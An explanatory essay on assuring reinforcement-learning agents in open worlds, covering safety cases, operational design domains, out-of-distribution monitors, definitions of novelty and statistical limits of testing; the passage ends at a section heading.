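# Assuring reinforcement learning in open worlds where unknown events cannot be listed in advance

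## What it means to assure a learning agent in an open world

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) lists steering stratospheric balloons and controlling blood glucose among the applications of RL. The designer decides what counts as success and leaves the method to the training. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes this as specifying what the agent should want rather than how it should behave.

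Reinforcement learning suits tasks for which nobody can write good instructions, but the resulting behaviour is hard to vouch for. Engineers cannot check the behaviour by reading it, because nobody wrote it down, and training covers only some of the situations that the agent will later meet. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. For a learning agent used outside the laboratory, that evidence has to cover situations that its engineers neither tried nor thought of.

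### A robot arm learns to pick up a box

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simulated task that illustrates the parts of reinforcement learning. An arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper has to grasp a box on a table and bring it to a target point on the table or in the air above it. The *state* is the situation at a given moment. According to the documentation of the current version, the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, it consists of 25 numbers for the positions, rotations and speeds of the gripper and box, and three more for the target. An *action* is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close its fingers. The agent picks a new action 25 times a second and after each one receives a *reward*, which is 0 if the box is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. An attempt normally lasts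 50 steps, or two seconds.

A *state-action pair* is a state and an action that the agent could take in it. A *transition* is a state-action pair together with the state that follows. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it.

Researchers model such a task as a *Markov decision process*. This has five ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

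G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. A γ below 1 makes early rewards count for more. In an example by Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The agent typically does not know the probabilities P, which is why it has to learn by acting.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, treats this as a restriction on the state, meaning on what designers put into it. The arm's 25 numbers leave out the weight of the box. This is harmless while every box weighs the same because, as Haider and colleagues point out, an agent can infer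 a hidden quantity from experience as long as the quantity stays constant. Once the weight changes, the agent no longer observes the full state.

Haider and colleagues trained a policy on this task for three million steps, or about 33 hours of simulated movement at 25 decisions a second. They then froze its parameters so that it stopped learning. In 100 further attempts under training conditions, it succeeded 99 times. Freezing separates *training*, where dropping a simulated box does no harm, from *deployment*, where failures matter. Some systems have no such separation. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) consider agents that keep learning in use and so may decide differently from one day to the next. With a frozen policy, engineers at least examine the same program that they release, though they still can't be sure what situations it will face.

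### Specifications and safety cases

Safe behaviour has to be defined separately from success. Nothing in the arm's reward concerns dropping the box. If the arm drops it, picks it up again and delivers it, the attempt loses a few points but still counts as a success. Haider and colleagues kept a separate count of safety-critical attempts, in which the box fell from a height of more than 10 centimetres. In one test they made the box twenty times heavier. The frozen policy then succeeded in 82 attempts out of 100, but the box fell in 30, so at least 12 of the successful attempts must have included a fall.

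Safety engineers start from hazards. Bragg and Habli define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and an accident as the harm that results when a hazard is not controlled well enough. Their example is a canister of high-pressure gas, which may burst. A stronger canister lowers the risk, and a release valve lowers it further. Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Assurance requires that the remaining risk be acceptable for the intended use, not that it be zero.

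Before deployment, engineers record these decisions in a *specification*, the written statement of operating conditions and required behaviour. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, develop one for a simulated delivery vehicle controlled by an RL policy. The vehicle has to cross an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. A structured hazard study showed that a total of about 20 time steps in the zones could put the goods at substantial risk, and the researchers noted that retrieving a damaged vehicle would endanger workers. They wrote three requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, it must spend no longer than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone, and it must avoid the obstacle. They attach a probability of 0.1 to the last requirement. The zone and collision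 requirements each came from a danger that someone had identified beforehand.

A system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated range of conditions for which engineers design it and claim it is safe. An ODD might set a maximum wind speed or amount of rain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that nobody can assume the safety guarantees still hold outside the ODD, and that in complex surroundings it is not simple to tell when the system has left it.

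The *safety case* is the document that ties these pieces together. BSI, the British standards body, defines it in *safety case* (2023) as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines it similarly and adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Safety cases have lately become central to the regulation of driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under an earlier draft, summarised in the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers were expected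 to use the safety case to show that they had identified and mitigated the hazards.

Conventional assurance starts with identifying hazards and relies heavily on that step. Engineers predict how the system will behave and what it will interact with, then apply techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it, or failure modes and effects analysis, which works forwards from each way a component could fail. From the results they derive constraints, and they collect evidence that the system respects them. According to Hodge and colleagues, this approach is highly conservative and needs most of the safety knowledge in advance. For example, the canister's makers can choose a wall thickness with a good margin only because they know the pressure to expect. Bragg and Habli add that such a safety case stays valid only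 while the predictions behind it hold, and that engineers have to reopen the argument when those predictions fail.

### Closed and open worlds

Much of machine learning has rested on the *closed-world assumption* that deployment will present only situations drawn in the same way as those in training. These situations can still vary unpredictably. In the arm's task, the simulator places the box at random, up to 15 centimetres to either side of the gripper along each axis of the table, and chooses a random target. The agent cannot predict either, but it has practised on thousands of draws from the same ranges, and the box's size, its weight and the friction in the joints never vary. The agent's 99 successes in 100 attempts were achieved under these conditions.

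An *open world* is a deployment setting where situations arise that nobody anticipated or trained for. *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, a research project abstract from the Future of Life Institute, describes it as a setting where the agent has no model of most aspects of its environment. When Haider and colleagues doubled the box in each dimension, the same frozen policy succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts, and 52 attempts included a dangerous fall. The policy still produced an action at every step, because an ordinary RL policy returns an output for any input, and the output doesn't show whether the input is unfamiliar.

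Driverless cars are a current example of this setting, though not of RL in particular. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, corrective measures had followed similar incidents in May. The company had also recalled cars for passing stopped school buses and paused service in two states because its cars were entering flooded streets. Engineers can easily name ordinary hazards like a flooded street or a closed ramp in advance, but they cannot as easily describe every form each might take.

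### From trying everything to watching the agent

Hodge and colleagues at the University of York wrote in October 2025 that fully assuring an RL system would mean trying every state-action pair and arriving at a policy that handles each one safely. They make this claim in a single sentence of a long review and offer no proof. Trying every pair would not be enough, because the policy could still respond badly to some of them. They also argue in the review that nobody can eliminate or even anticipate unknown events in open worlds, because no specification captures the full variety of the environment. For example, a pedestrian may do something unexpected, or a warehouse robot may come upon a new type of obstacle.

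Their answer is a *safety filter*, which monitors the system during training, testing and operation, and modifies or overrides the planned action when harm looks likely. Part of this monitoring is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) detection, which looks for anything that differs, by some stated measure, from what the training process produced. For instance, an OOD detector can compare observed behaviour with the behaviour learned in training, and so detect a change in how the world responds, such as reduced tyre grip.

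Haider and colleagues had already described how engineers might build such a defence. The engineers first define the ODD. They then work out how unknown events could show up in the task, without trying to name them, and design a detector to suit. They set a threshold for the detector's score, and an alarm goes off when the score crosses it. Finally, they choose a *fallback policy*, the behaviour that takes over after an alarm. For the arm, this was to stop moving.

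The underlying design predates its use in RL. Control engineers have long placed an unverified controller behind a check, with a certified backup that takes over when the check fails, as in the well-known Simplex architecture. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that if the safety case attaches to the check instead of the policy, developers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety argument. The paper adds that, to its authors' knowledge, no one had precisely stated the conditions under which this works.

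### The substitution argument

Put together, these proposals amount to an argument that runtime monitoring can stand in for a complete specification. *Substitution argument* is a convenient name for it. None of the works above sets it out in quite this form, but its premises are these:

1. Engineers cannot list or try all situations beforehand.
2. In situations like those of training, tests have shown the policy to be acceptably safe.
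3. A monitor can detect when the agent leaves those situations or comes near a stated limit.
4. It does so early enough for a response to help, and without too many false alarms.
5. The fallback policy is safe in the situation that has arisen.

Therefore the risk can be acceptable without a complete specification.

The third premise covers two sorts of *runtime monitor*, a component that watches the agent in operation and can raise an alarm. A *property monitor* checks a written rule, such as the delivery vehicle's 20 time steps. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar the situation is and needs no rule about the particular danger. For the fourth premise, engineers can set figures in advance for two rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of cases needing an alarm that get one, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that trigger one. Hodge and colleagues recommend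 that a specification fix a number for each, since a request for "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no measurable target. These rates don't cover timing, and an alarm is useless if it goes off after the box has hit the floor.

A little probability shows how the premises fit together. Take one kind of harm and sort the agent's runs into three groups. In *familiar* runs the agent stays among situations like those of training and clear of the stated limits. In *caught* runs it does not, and an alarm comes in time. In *missed* runs it does not, and the alarm comes too late or never. Then

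P(harm) = P(familiar) × P(harm | familiar) + P(caught) × P(harm | caught) + P(missed) × P(harm | missed).

The second premise keeps the first product small, and the fifth does the same for the second product. The third and fourth premises together shrink the last product by making missed runs rare. False alarms affect the sum through the first product, because they make the fallback take over in situations that the policy could have handled. The first premise does not appear in the sum but gives the reason for wanting a substitute. No term requires a list of the unfamiliar situations, which makes the argument attractive in an open world. However, people still have to write down the ODD and the limits that property monitors check before deployment begins.

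## What counts as an unknown event

The substitution argument needs a monitor that can detect when an agent has left the situations it trained on. The monitor's builder has to decide what it should look for, because the word "unknown" is not specific enough. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) informally describes novelty as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". Whether an event is unknown therefore depends on who is observing it and when. A heavy box may be unknown to the robot arm but not to the person who loaded it, and an event that surprises the engineers in March can be on their list of known events by April.

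### Four ideas that often travel together

A situation may be one the designers never thought of, unlike anything in the agent's training, outside the ODD, or one where this particular policy does harm. Bad accidents often combine all four, which is perhaps why people treat them as the same, but each can occur without the others.

Some situations are unknown only to the designers. An arm that learns by trial and error may well have knocked the box into positions no engineer pictured, such as leaning against one finger of the gripper. If the arm has practised recovering from that position, the situation is familiar to the agent, inside the ODD and harmless.

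Changed gravity can be unfamiliar to the agent and nothing worse. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, studied CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent chose each push by predicting its result. When they altered gravity but left the old value in the agent's predictions, it balanced the pole just as well across a wide range of values. The experimenters knew about the change, and an ODD could easily allow for it. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, because it changes which push is correct. Boult and colleagues therefore measure harm to the task separately from novelty, as *regret*:

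regret = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a\*)

Here ℓ is the loss in world state w, a is the agent's action and a\* is the best one available. They call a novelty "managed" if the agent's regret is small or zero.

A system can be outside its ODD and still work correctly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD included a permitted range of positions and angles, and only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset fell within it. They removed the others. Had they kept them, the network would have been trained on situations outside its own ODD. In testing, a check on position and angle rejected about a fifth of the images, but the network had located the runway correctly in more than three-quarters of the rejected images.

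The same test also shows failures in familiar situations. The network made errors on about 20% of the images, and nearly two-thirds of these errors were on images that had passed both the ODD check and a simple test for unusual brightness, colour saturation and visual detail. A finer test of familiarity might have caught some of them, though probably not all. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, so it got about 6% wrong even though their source was not unusual. It was still right on 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. These image experiments do not depend on RL, but an RL policy can likewise fail in a situation that it met in training and never learned to handle.

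The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 separates two of the four ideas. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. This leaves open whose knowledge counts. Haider and colleagues explain the standard's "unknown unknowns" in one place as conditions that nobody considered at design time, and in another as scenarios that did not occur in training. The two explanations cover different events, because an engineer can consider a condition without training the agent on it.

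### The world, the ODD and the gaps in the model

Hodge and colleagues draw a map of nested regions. The outermost is the world, meaning everything the system could experience. The ODD sits inside the world, and the part that the trained model covers sits inside the ODD. The model's region has holes where training failed, even though the model supposedly covers them.

A traffic-sign detector for European cars illustrates the map. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign with only a few training images lies inside the ODD but outside the part that the model covers. A sign that the model failed to learn because the developers tuned training for the best overall score falls into one of the holes. For a car meant to drive itself anywhere, the ODD is the whole world, so a check for leaving the ODD would never detect anything.

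Hodge and colleagues count the holes as OOD with respect to the model. That label is misleading if OOD means unlike the training data, because the missed sign may have been in the training data. Dario and colleagues call such cases in-distribution errors. Dario and colleagues' map also includes a region that Hodge and colleagues do not mark, where the model handles unfamiliar input correctly. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity will miss the holes and raise alarms where the model generalises successfully.

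Gaps in a model's scope are harder to find for a policy than for a classifier. Guérin and colleagues define scope as the set of inputs on which a model's answer matches the true one. People can label images with true answers, but nobody has a list of correct actions for the robot arm. Engineers have to judge an action by its consequences, and a bad grip may not cause the arm to drop the box until many steps later.

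### Three causes, and which of them are known unknowns

Haider and colleagues name three causes of unknown situations in RL. The environment may change after training, because of outside influences or because the training left out some aspect of the problem. The agent may have explored too little, so that parts of an unchanged environment, including very rare events, are new to it. Or the agent may have learned too little from its experience, for instance because its network was too small or because later training erased what it had learned. On the map of Hodge and colleagues, poor exploration leaves parts of the ODD uncovered, and poor learning leaves gaps in the covered part. A change in the environment may take the agent outside the ODD, or it may produce situations within the ODD that the agent hasn't experienced.

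Haider and colleagues call insufficient exploration and insufficient learning *known unknowns*, because engineers could in principle find both in the training environment. They call a changed environment an *unknown unknown*, because no amount of more training in the old environment would reveal it.

This sorts events by where a search could find them, rather than by whether anyone has thought of them. Engineers can easily foresee a heavier box, although the training environment contains none. More exploration might also find a rare tangle of box and gripper that no one has thought of. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the term differently. Its example is an image classifier that had wrongly learned to tell animals apart by colour, so white dogs were unknown unknowns for the model even though people are familiar with them.

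### Definitions of unfamiliarity, and a heavy box

A detector needs a more exact definition of an unknown event than "new". Haider and colleagues give one strict definition and seven looser ones based on similarity. The arm's pick-and-place task shows well how they differ. For example, the box on the table could look the same as always but weigh twenty times as much, and the arm's 25 numbers do not include its weight.

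The strictest definition, **exact match**, counts everything the agent did not directly encounter in training as unknown, whether the comparison is between states, transitions or entire attempts. Haider and colleagues see its appeal for safety, since the agent's behaviour in every known situation is already on record. But positions and speeds vary continuously, so hardly any state recurs exactly. An alarm using this definition would go off for the heavy box before contact, but also for practically every normal box.

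**Distance between states.** A looser rule treats a state s′ as familiar if it lies close enough to some training state s:

sim(s, s′) = −‖s − s′‖ₚ = −(Σᵢ |sᵢ − s′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is the negative of straight-line distance, so higher values mean greater similarity. The heavy box at rest produces the same numbers as a normal one, so the definition misses it. Such distances also depend on the choice of units, as Boult and colleagues point out. Recording speeds in millimetres per second instead of metres per second would make them outweigh the positions.

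**Distance between trajectories.** A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, and one can add up the distances between two trajectories step by step:

sim(τ, τ′) = −Σₜ d(τₜ, τ′ₜ)

The frozen policy receives its usual inputs and approaches the heavy box as it would any other, so the box again counts as familiar until the gripper reaches it. The measure also ignores shape. In an example drawn by Haider and colleagues, a path with the same shape as the training paths but farther away scores as less similar to them than a nearby path with an entirely different shape.

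**Difference in the underlying process.** Instead of comparing experiences, one can compare the processes that generate them. If a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ describes the training states, the density p(s′ | μ, Σ) shows how typical a new state is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, compares the training process M with the deployment process M′. Since real processes are rarely so simple, Haider and colleagues also suggest a learned dynamics model f, which predicts each next state:

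sim(M, M′) = −d(f(s′ₜ, a′ₜ), s′ₜ₊₁)

Under the definition, the process has been different from the start, because lifting this box would have a different result. The monitor can't measure that difference yet, because it receives only transitions that have already happened, and the gripper has moved through empty air as predicted. The prediction error can rise only when the arm tries to move the box.

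A change of context alters a parameter but leaves the basic process the same. A contextual Markov decision process represents such parameters with a variable c and assigns a process M(c) to each value of c. If c is weight, an unusually heavy box can be recognized as unfamiliar before contact, provided a scale or label gives its weight. But someone must already have decided that weight was worth measuring, so an unusual weight is no longer much of an unknown.

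**Meaning.** Two situations might count as similar if they mean the same thing, as two photographs of dogs do even though their pixels differ. Haider and colleagues know of no universal way to measure this kind of similarity. If meaning is the type of object, a box that proved too heavy for the arm to lift still counts as similar to other boxes.

**Value.** Two states might count as similar if they lead to similar future reward. By this standard, the heavy box differs from a normal one even before contact, since attempts with it averaged a total reward of −19.4, against −7.0 for normal boxes. But a value estimate calculated from the usual numbers would be the same for both until contact. A deployed system also usually has no access to the reward.

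**Task.** Finally, similarity might refer to the task. If the arm had to throw boxes instead of picking them up, it would go through completely different states even though the environment was unchanged. The heavy box doesn't change the task, so it never becomes unfamiliar under this definition.

Before the arm touches the box, only a separate measurement of weight distinguishes the heavy box from a normal one. Boult and colleagues would call the heavy box an *imperceptible* novelty, meaning that it exists in the world but does not show in the observations. A detector is limited by the definition it implements and the measurements it receives, so engineers who expect changes in weight must either measure weight directly or accept that the first warning will come after contact.

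### What has changed, and who changed it

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, classify anomalies by what they change in the interaction between agent and environment. A *sensory shift* changes the observations but not the dynamics, as dust on a camera lens does. A *semantic shift* changes the dynamics, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), as a change in gravity does. The heavy box is a semantic shift. The term *semantic shift* comes from image classification, where it refers to changes in the labels, such as a new class of object. RL has no labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues apply the term to the dynamics instead, where it has little to do with similarity of meaning.

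Sensory shifts can occur without producing strange observations. In a simulated moon lander, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier, so each was normal on its own but arrived late. Boult and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a transmission glitch makes a familiar scene look new. They call this *faux* novelty because nothing in the world has changed.

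Some events fit neither category. When Haider and colleagues placed the normal box near the edge of the table, only the starting position was new, while the arm's sensors and the physics stayed the same. Their formal description of the process covers this case because it includes the distribution of starting states as well as the dynamics.

It also matters whether the world imposes an event or the agent causes it. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision system was trained on daytime images. The drone has no control over nightfall. But suppose it has also learned, while flying slowly and cautiously, how others react to it. If it then uses those predictions to fly aggressively, it creates encounters for which it has no data. The paper calls such shifts "ego-influenced" and notes that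 a drone can reduce them by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

An RL agent helps determine what it experiences, because each action affects the next state. Mittag and colleagues had to allow for this in their tests. They could add sensor noise to a recording afterwards, but they had to introduce a stuck engine control during a live run. The lander keeps repeating the wrong action and the policy responds to the result, which leads to states that no edited recording would contain. Although the fault is external, the agent's responses help produce many of the unusual states that follow.

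A frozen policy in an unchanged environment has less scope to cause novel events. Apart from rare chance events, it will mostly revisit the kinds of states it reached in tests under the same conditions. Something else usually has to change before novel events occur, and operators often make that change. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that switches from cleaning to delivering medicines, or from dealing with staff to dealing with patients. The robot will then encounter different things in the same building.

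### Testing on events that nobody has named

This makes it awkward to test for unknown unknowns. Haider and colleagues chose the heavy box and their other changes in advance, and they concede that, strictly speaking, each became a known unknown as soon as they defined it. They still consider the changes reasonable examples of unknown unknowns, because the agent's training had not included them and nobody can test on an event that remains entirely unknown. Boult and colleagues generalize the objection, arguing that any procedure that generates novelties from a fixed set of worlds and transformations defines a closed world, however large.

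An event usually counts as unknown if it is unknown to the people and programs under test. The US defence research agency DARPA organised its SAIL-ON programme on open-world novelty this way. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), some teams created novelties while others built agents to cope with them. They worked from a hierarchy of eight kinds, from new objects to new rules, goals and events. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results for a program that played Monopoly. A separately funded evaluator changed something during one of 100 games and kept the change for the rest. Across nine combinations of kind and difficulty, the program's detection score ranged from 32% to 90%. It won 76% of games without any novelty, 94% with one type and 29% with another. The program's builders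 did not choose these changes, so the test is fairer than one they might have written themselves. But the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to how the program would handle the next kind of change.

Researchers can get a similar effect without a second team by holding out one kind of event at a time. They develop the detector without it, test on it, and repeat with another kind. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) does this with four types of epileptic seizure in brain recordings. It notes that a detector may reject a recording because the patient is new to it, not because the seizure type is. The main test therefore uses new patients for the familiar types as well as the held-out one. An RL test needs the same care, because if the heavy boxes also started nearer the table's edge, a detector could score well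 without reacting to weight.

Held-out events are good stand-ins for future surprises only if the two are alike in ways that the detector can register. *DEEDEE* (2025) offers some evidence that they are. Its detector uses just two features, where an earlier one by Nasvytis and colleagues used hundreds, and the results suggest that many types of anomaly affect an agent's trajectories in related ways. However, Nasvytis and colleagues found that leading detectors failed to identify noise that was correlated over time, such as the noise dust on a lens would cause. Earlier tests had held out particular disturbances but had not included this whole family. They had mostly used noise that was independent from one step to the next, or fixed changes such as altered gravity.

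Another approach is to sample the world without naming events first. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 calls for known scenarios to be evaluated explicitly, and for statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Testers might drive on ordinary roads and record whatever happens. Once they identify a hazardous scenario, it counts as known, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes in a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Sampling avoids the problem of testers having to invent the surprises themselves. However, testers need a great deal of testing to encounter rare events, and no amount of it can sample a change that begins after testing has ended.

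## Why an agent cannot try every situation and action before deployment

The first premise of the substitution argument is that testers cannot try everything before deployment, so they have to guess at surprises. The usual defence of this premise is that there are too many state-action pairs. Engineers can do more about that obstacle than about three others, which would remain even in a task small enough to try in full: some events are too rare to turn up in testing, some mistakes end the experiment, and the deployment environment may differ from the test environment.

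### Too many combinations

The robot arm of Haider and colleagues has 25 numbers in its state and four in its action. They vary continuously, so counting the combinations requires a grid. Suppose engineers divide the range of each number into ten intervals and treat everything inside a cell as the same. The number of cells is then

10²⁵ × 10⁴ = 10²⁹.

A simulator running a million trials a second would need 10²³ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ years, to visit each cell once. That is more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. The policy trained for 3 million steps, so it visited at most three cells in every 10²³.

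The result depends heavily on the choice of ten intervals. With two intervals per number, there are 2²⁹ cells, about 537 million, and the same simulator can test them all in nine minutes. But a grid that coarse records only whether the box is in the upper or lower half of its range, which is too little to judge a grip. Richard Bellman called this exponential growth in the number of cells as variables are added the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng (2022) give the general form in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Approximating a function of d variables to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations if all we know about the function is that it changes at a limited rate.

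One visit per cell is enough only if an action always has the same result in the same state. When results are random, the agent has to repeat its trials, and theorists have worked out how often. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of a bound that goes back to work by Azar and others in 2013. For S states, A actions, a discount factor γ and a tolerance ε, which is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one, the total number of trials has to exceed roughly

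SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. With too few trials, any learning algorithm will miss the tolerance at least a quarter of the time on some task.

The proof uses a family of almost identical tasks. The agent earns reward while it stays where it is, and every action carries some risk of moving it to a dead end. The same action is slightly the safest in almost every state, but in one state a different action may be safer. Trying other state-action pairs gives no information about where the exception is, so the agent has to try every pair many times. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.98, the tolerance is 1 when returns can reach 50, and there are 10²⁹ pairs. With the constants from the proof, even 1,900 trials of every pair would be too few in the worst case.

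Chen and colleagues let the learner sample any pair it likes. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, study an agent that has to find its own way to each state, in attempts of H steps. If an algorithm always returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, then on some task it needs an average of at least

(1/3456) × (H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ)

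attempts. This bound assumes a finite number of states, a tolerance of at most H/24, a δ of at most 1/16 and an environment whose probabilities may change from step to step within an attempt. If they stay fixed, H³ becomes H². *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that matches the lower bound for this kind of problem up to logarithmic factors, so there is little room to strengthen it.

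The arm is an easier case than the ones these theorems describe. They treat every pair of situation and action as unrelated to every other, but a box held 10 centimetres above the table behaves much like one held at 11. They also apply to the hardest task of a given size. Finally, they measure lost reward, not danger, so an arm that never moves would score poorly even though it drops nothing.

### Too rare to turn up

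Even a task with few combinations can contain a dangerous event that almost never happens. Suppose a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n clean trials, at the usual 95% level, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

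For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when they see no harmful effects in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

The arm had no dangerous falls in its 100 attempts under training conditions. By the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that a failure happens no more than once in ten million attempts, engineers would need 30 million attempts without a failure. At two seconds each, that would take one arm almost two years. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 47 million. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% engineers would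 need about 46 million attempts without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble deployment and that the policy stays the same, so trials run before retraining no longer count. It also assumes that someone notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero harms.

Driverless cars are a well-known example. Human drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, according to Liu and Feng. By the rule of three, a driverless car would have to go 300 million miles without a fatality to show that it is no worse. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating safety in terms of fatalities and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take the test fleets of the time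 decades or even centuries to drive. Larger fleets would need less time, but miles driven after a car's release can't be used to justify releasing it.

For software that lives depend on, the targets are stricter still. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give the example of fewer than one hazardous behaviour in 10⁹ units of operating time. If the unit is an hour, then by the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without hazardous behaviour, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such figures. They also considered extrapolating from the falling failure rate as developers fix faults, and building in fault tolerance by running several separately written versions, but neither removed the difficulty. Littlewood, in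 *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is fairly modest.

These calculations ignore everything known about a system except its test record. A researcher who had reworked the driving problem with colleagues objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a system-safety mailing list. Because developers take many precautions when building a vehicle, the researcher argued, it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that their system fails once in a billion trials, and see a 1% chance that it has a flaw that causes a failure once in a thousand. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the probability of the flaw drops below one in two million. But if the flaw would cause a failure only once in a million trials, its probability stays at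 almost 1% after the same test. The researcher accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove and that final confidence depends heavily on initial confidence.

The rarity of safety-critical events also makes learning harder. In many RL methods, training updates the policy by averaging small changes computed from each sample in a batch. Liu and Feng analyse a case where ordinary driving adds only noise to this average. Suppose the changes computed from ordinary samples are, on average, as large as those from safety-critical ones. If critical samples make up a share ρ of the total, the variance of the average is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if training ignored the ordinary samples. With one critical sample in a million, training needs at least a million times as much data for the same precision. Selecting the critical samples is also difficult. Crashes alone are not enough, because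 the policy also has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing.

### Kinds of event that have not happened yet

The rule of three applies to a failure that somebody can name and count. A different calculation, the *Good–Turing estimate*, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before. It is named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If n events have occurred, and N₁ kinds have occurred exactly once, then

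P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/n.

Suppose a warehouse robot has logged 100 interruptions. Blocked aisles account for 55, lost wireless signals for 30 and low batteries for 11. The other four are a spilled drink, a fallen shelf, a balloon and a pigeon, each logged once. The estimate is 4/100, so about one in 25 further interruptions should be something new.

This works because any event that is the only one of its kind in the log would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99. Four of the 100 events fit that description, so an event picked at random has a 4% chance of being one of them.

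The estimate does not require a list of the missing kinds, which is useful in an open world. But it gives only their combined probability, not how dangerous they are. It also depends on how people sort the events. If they group the balloon and the pigeon as airborne objects, that kind has occurred twice and the estimate halves to 2%. If they sort so broadly that every kind has occurred at least twice, the estimate falls to zero, even though unseen kinds may remain. Like the rule of three, it assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones.

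### Mistakes that end the experiment

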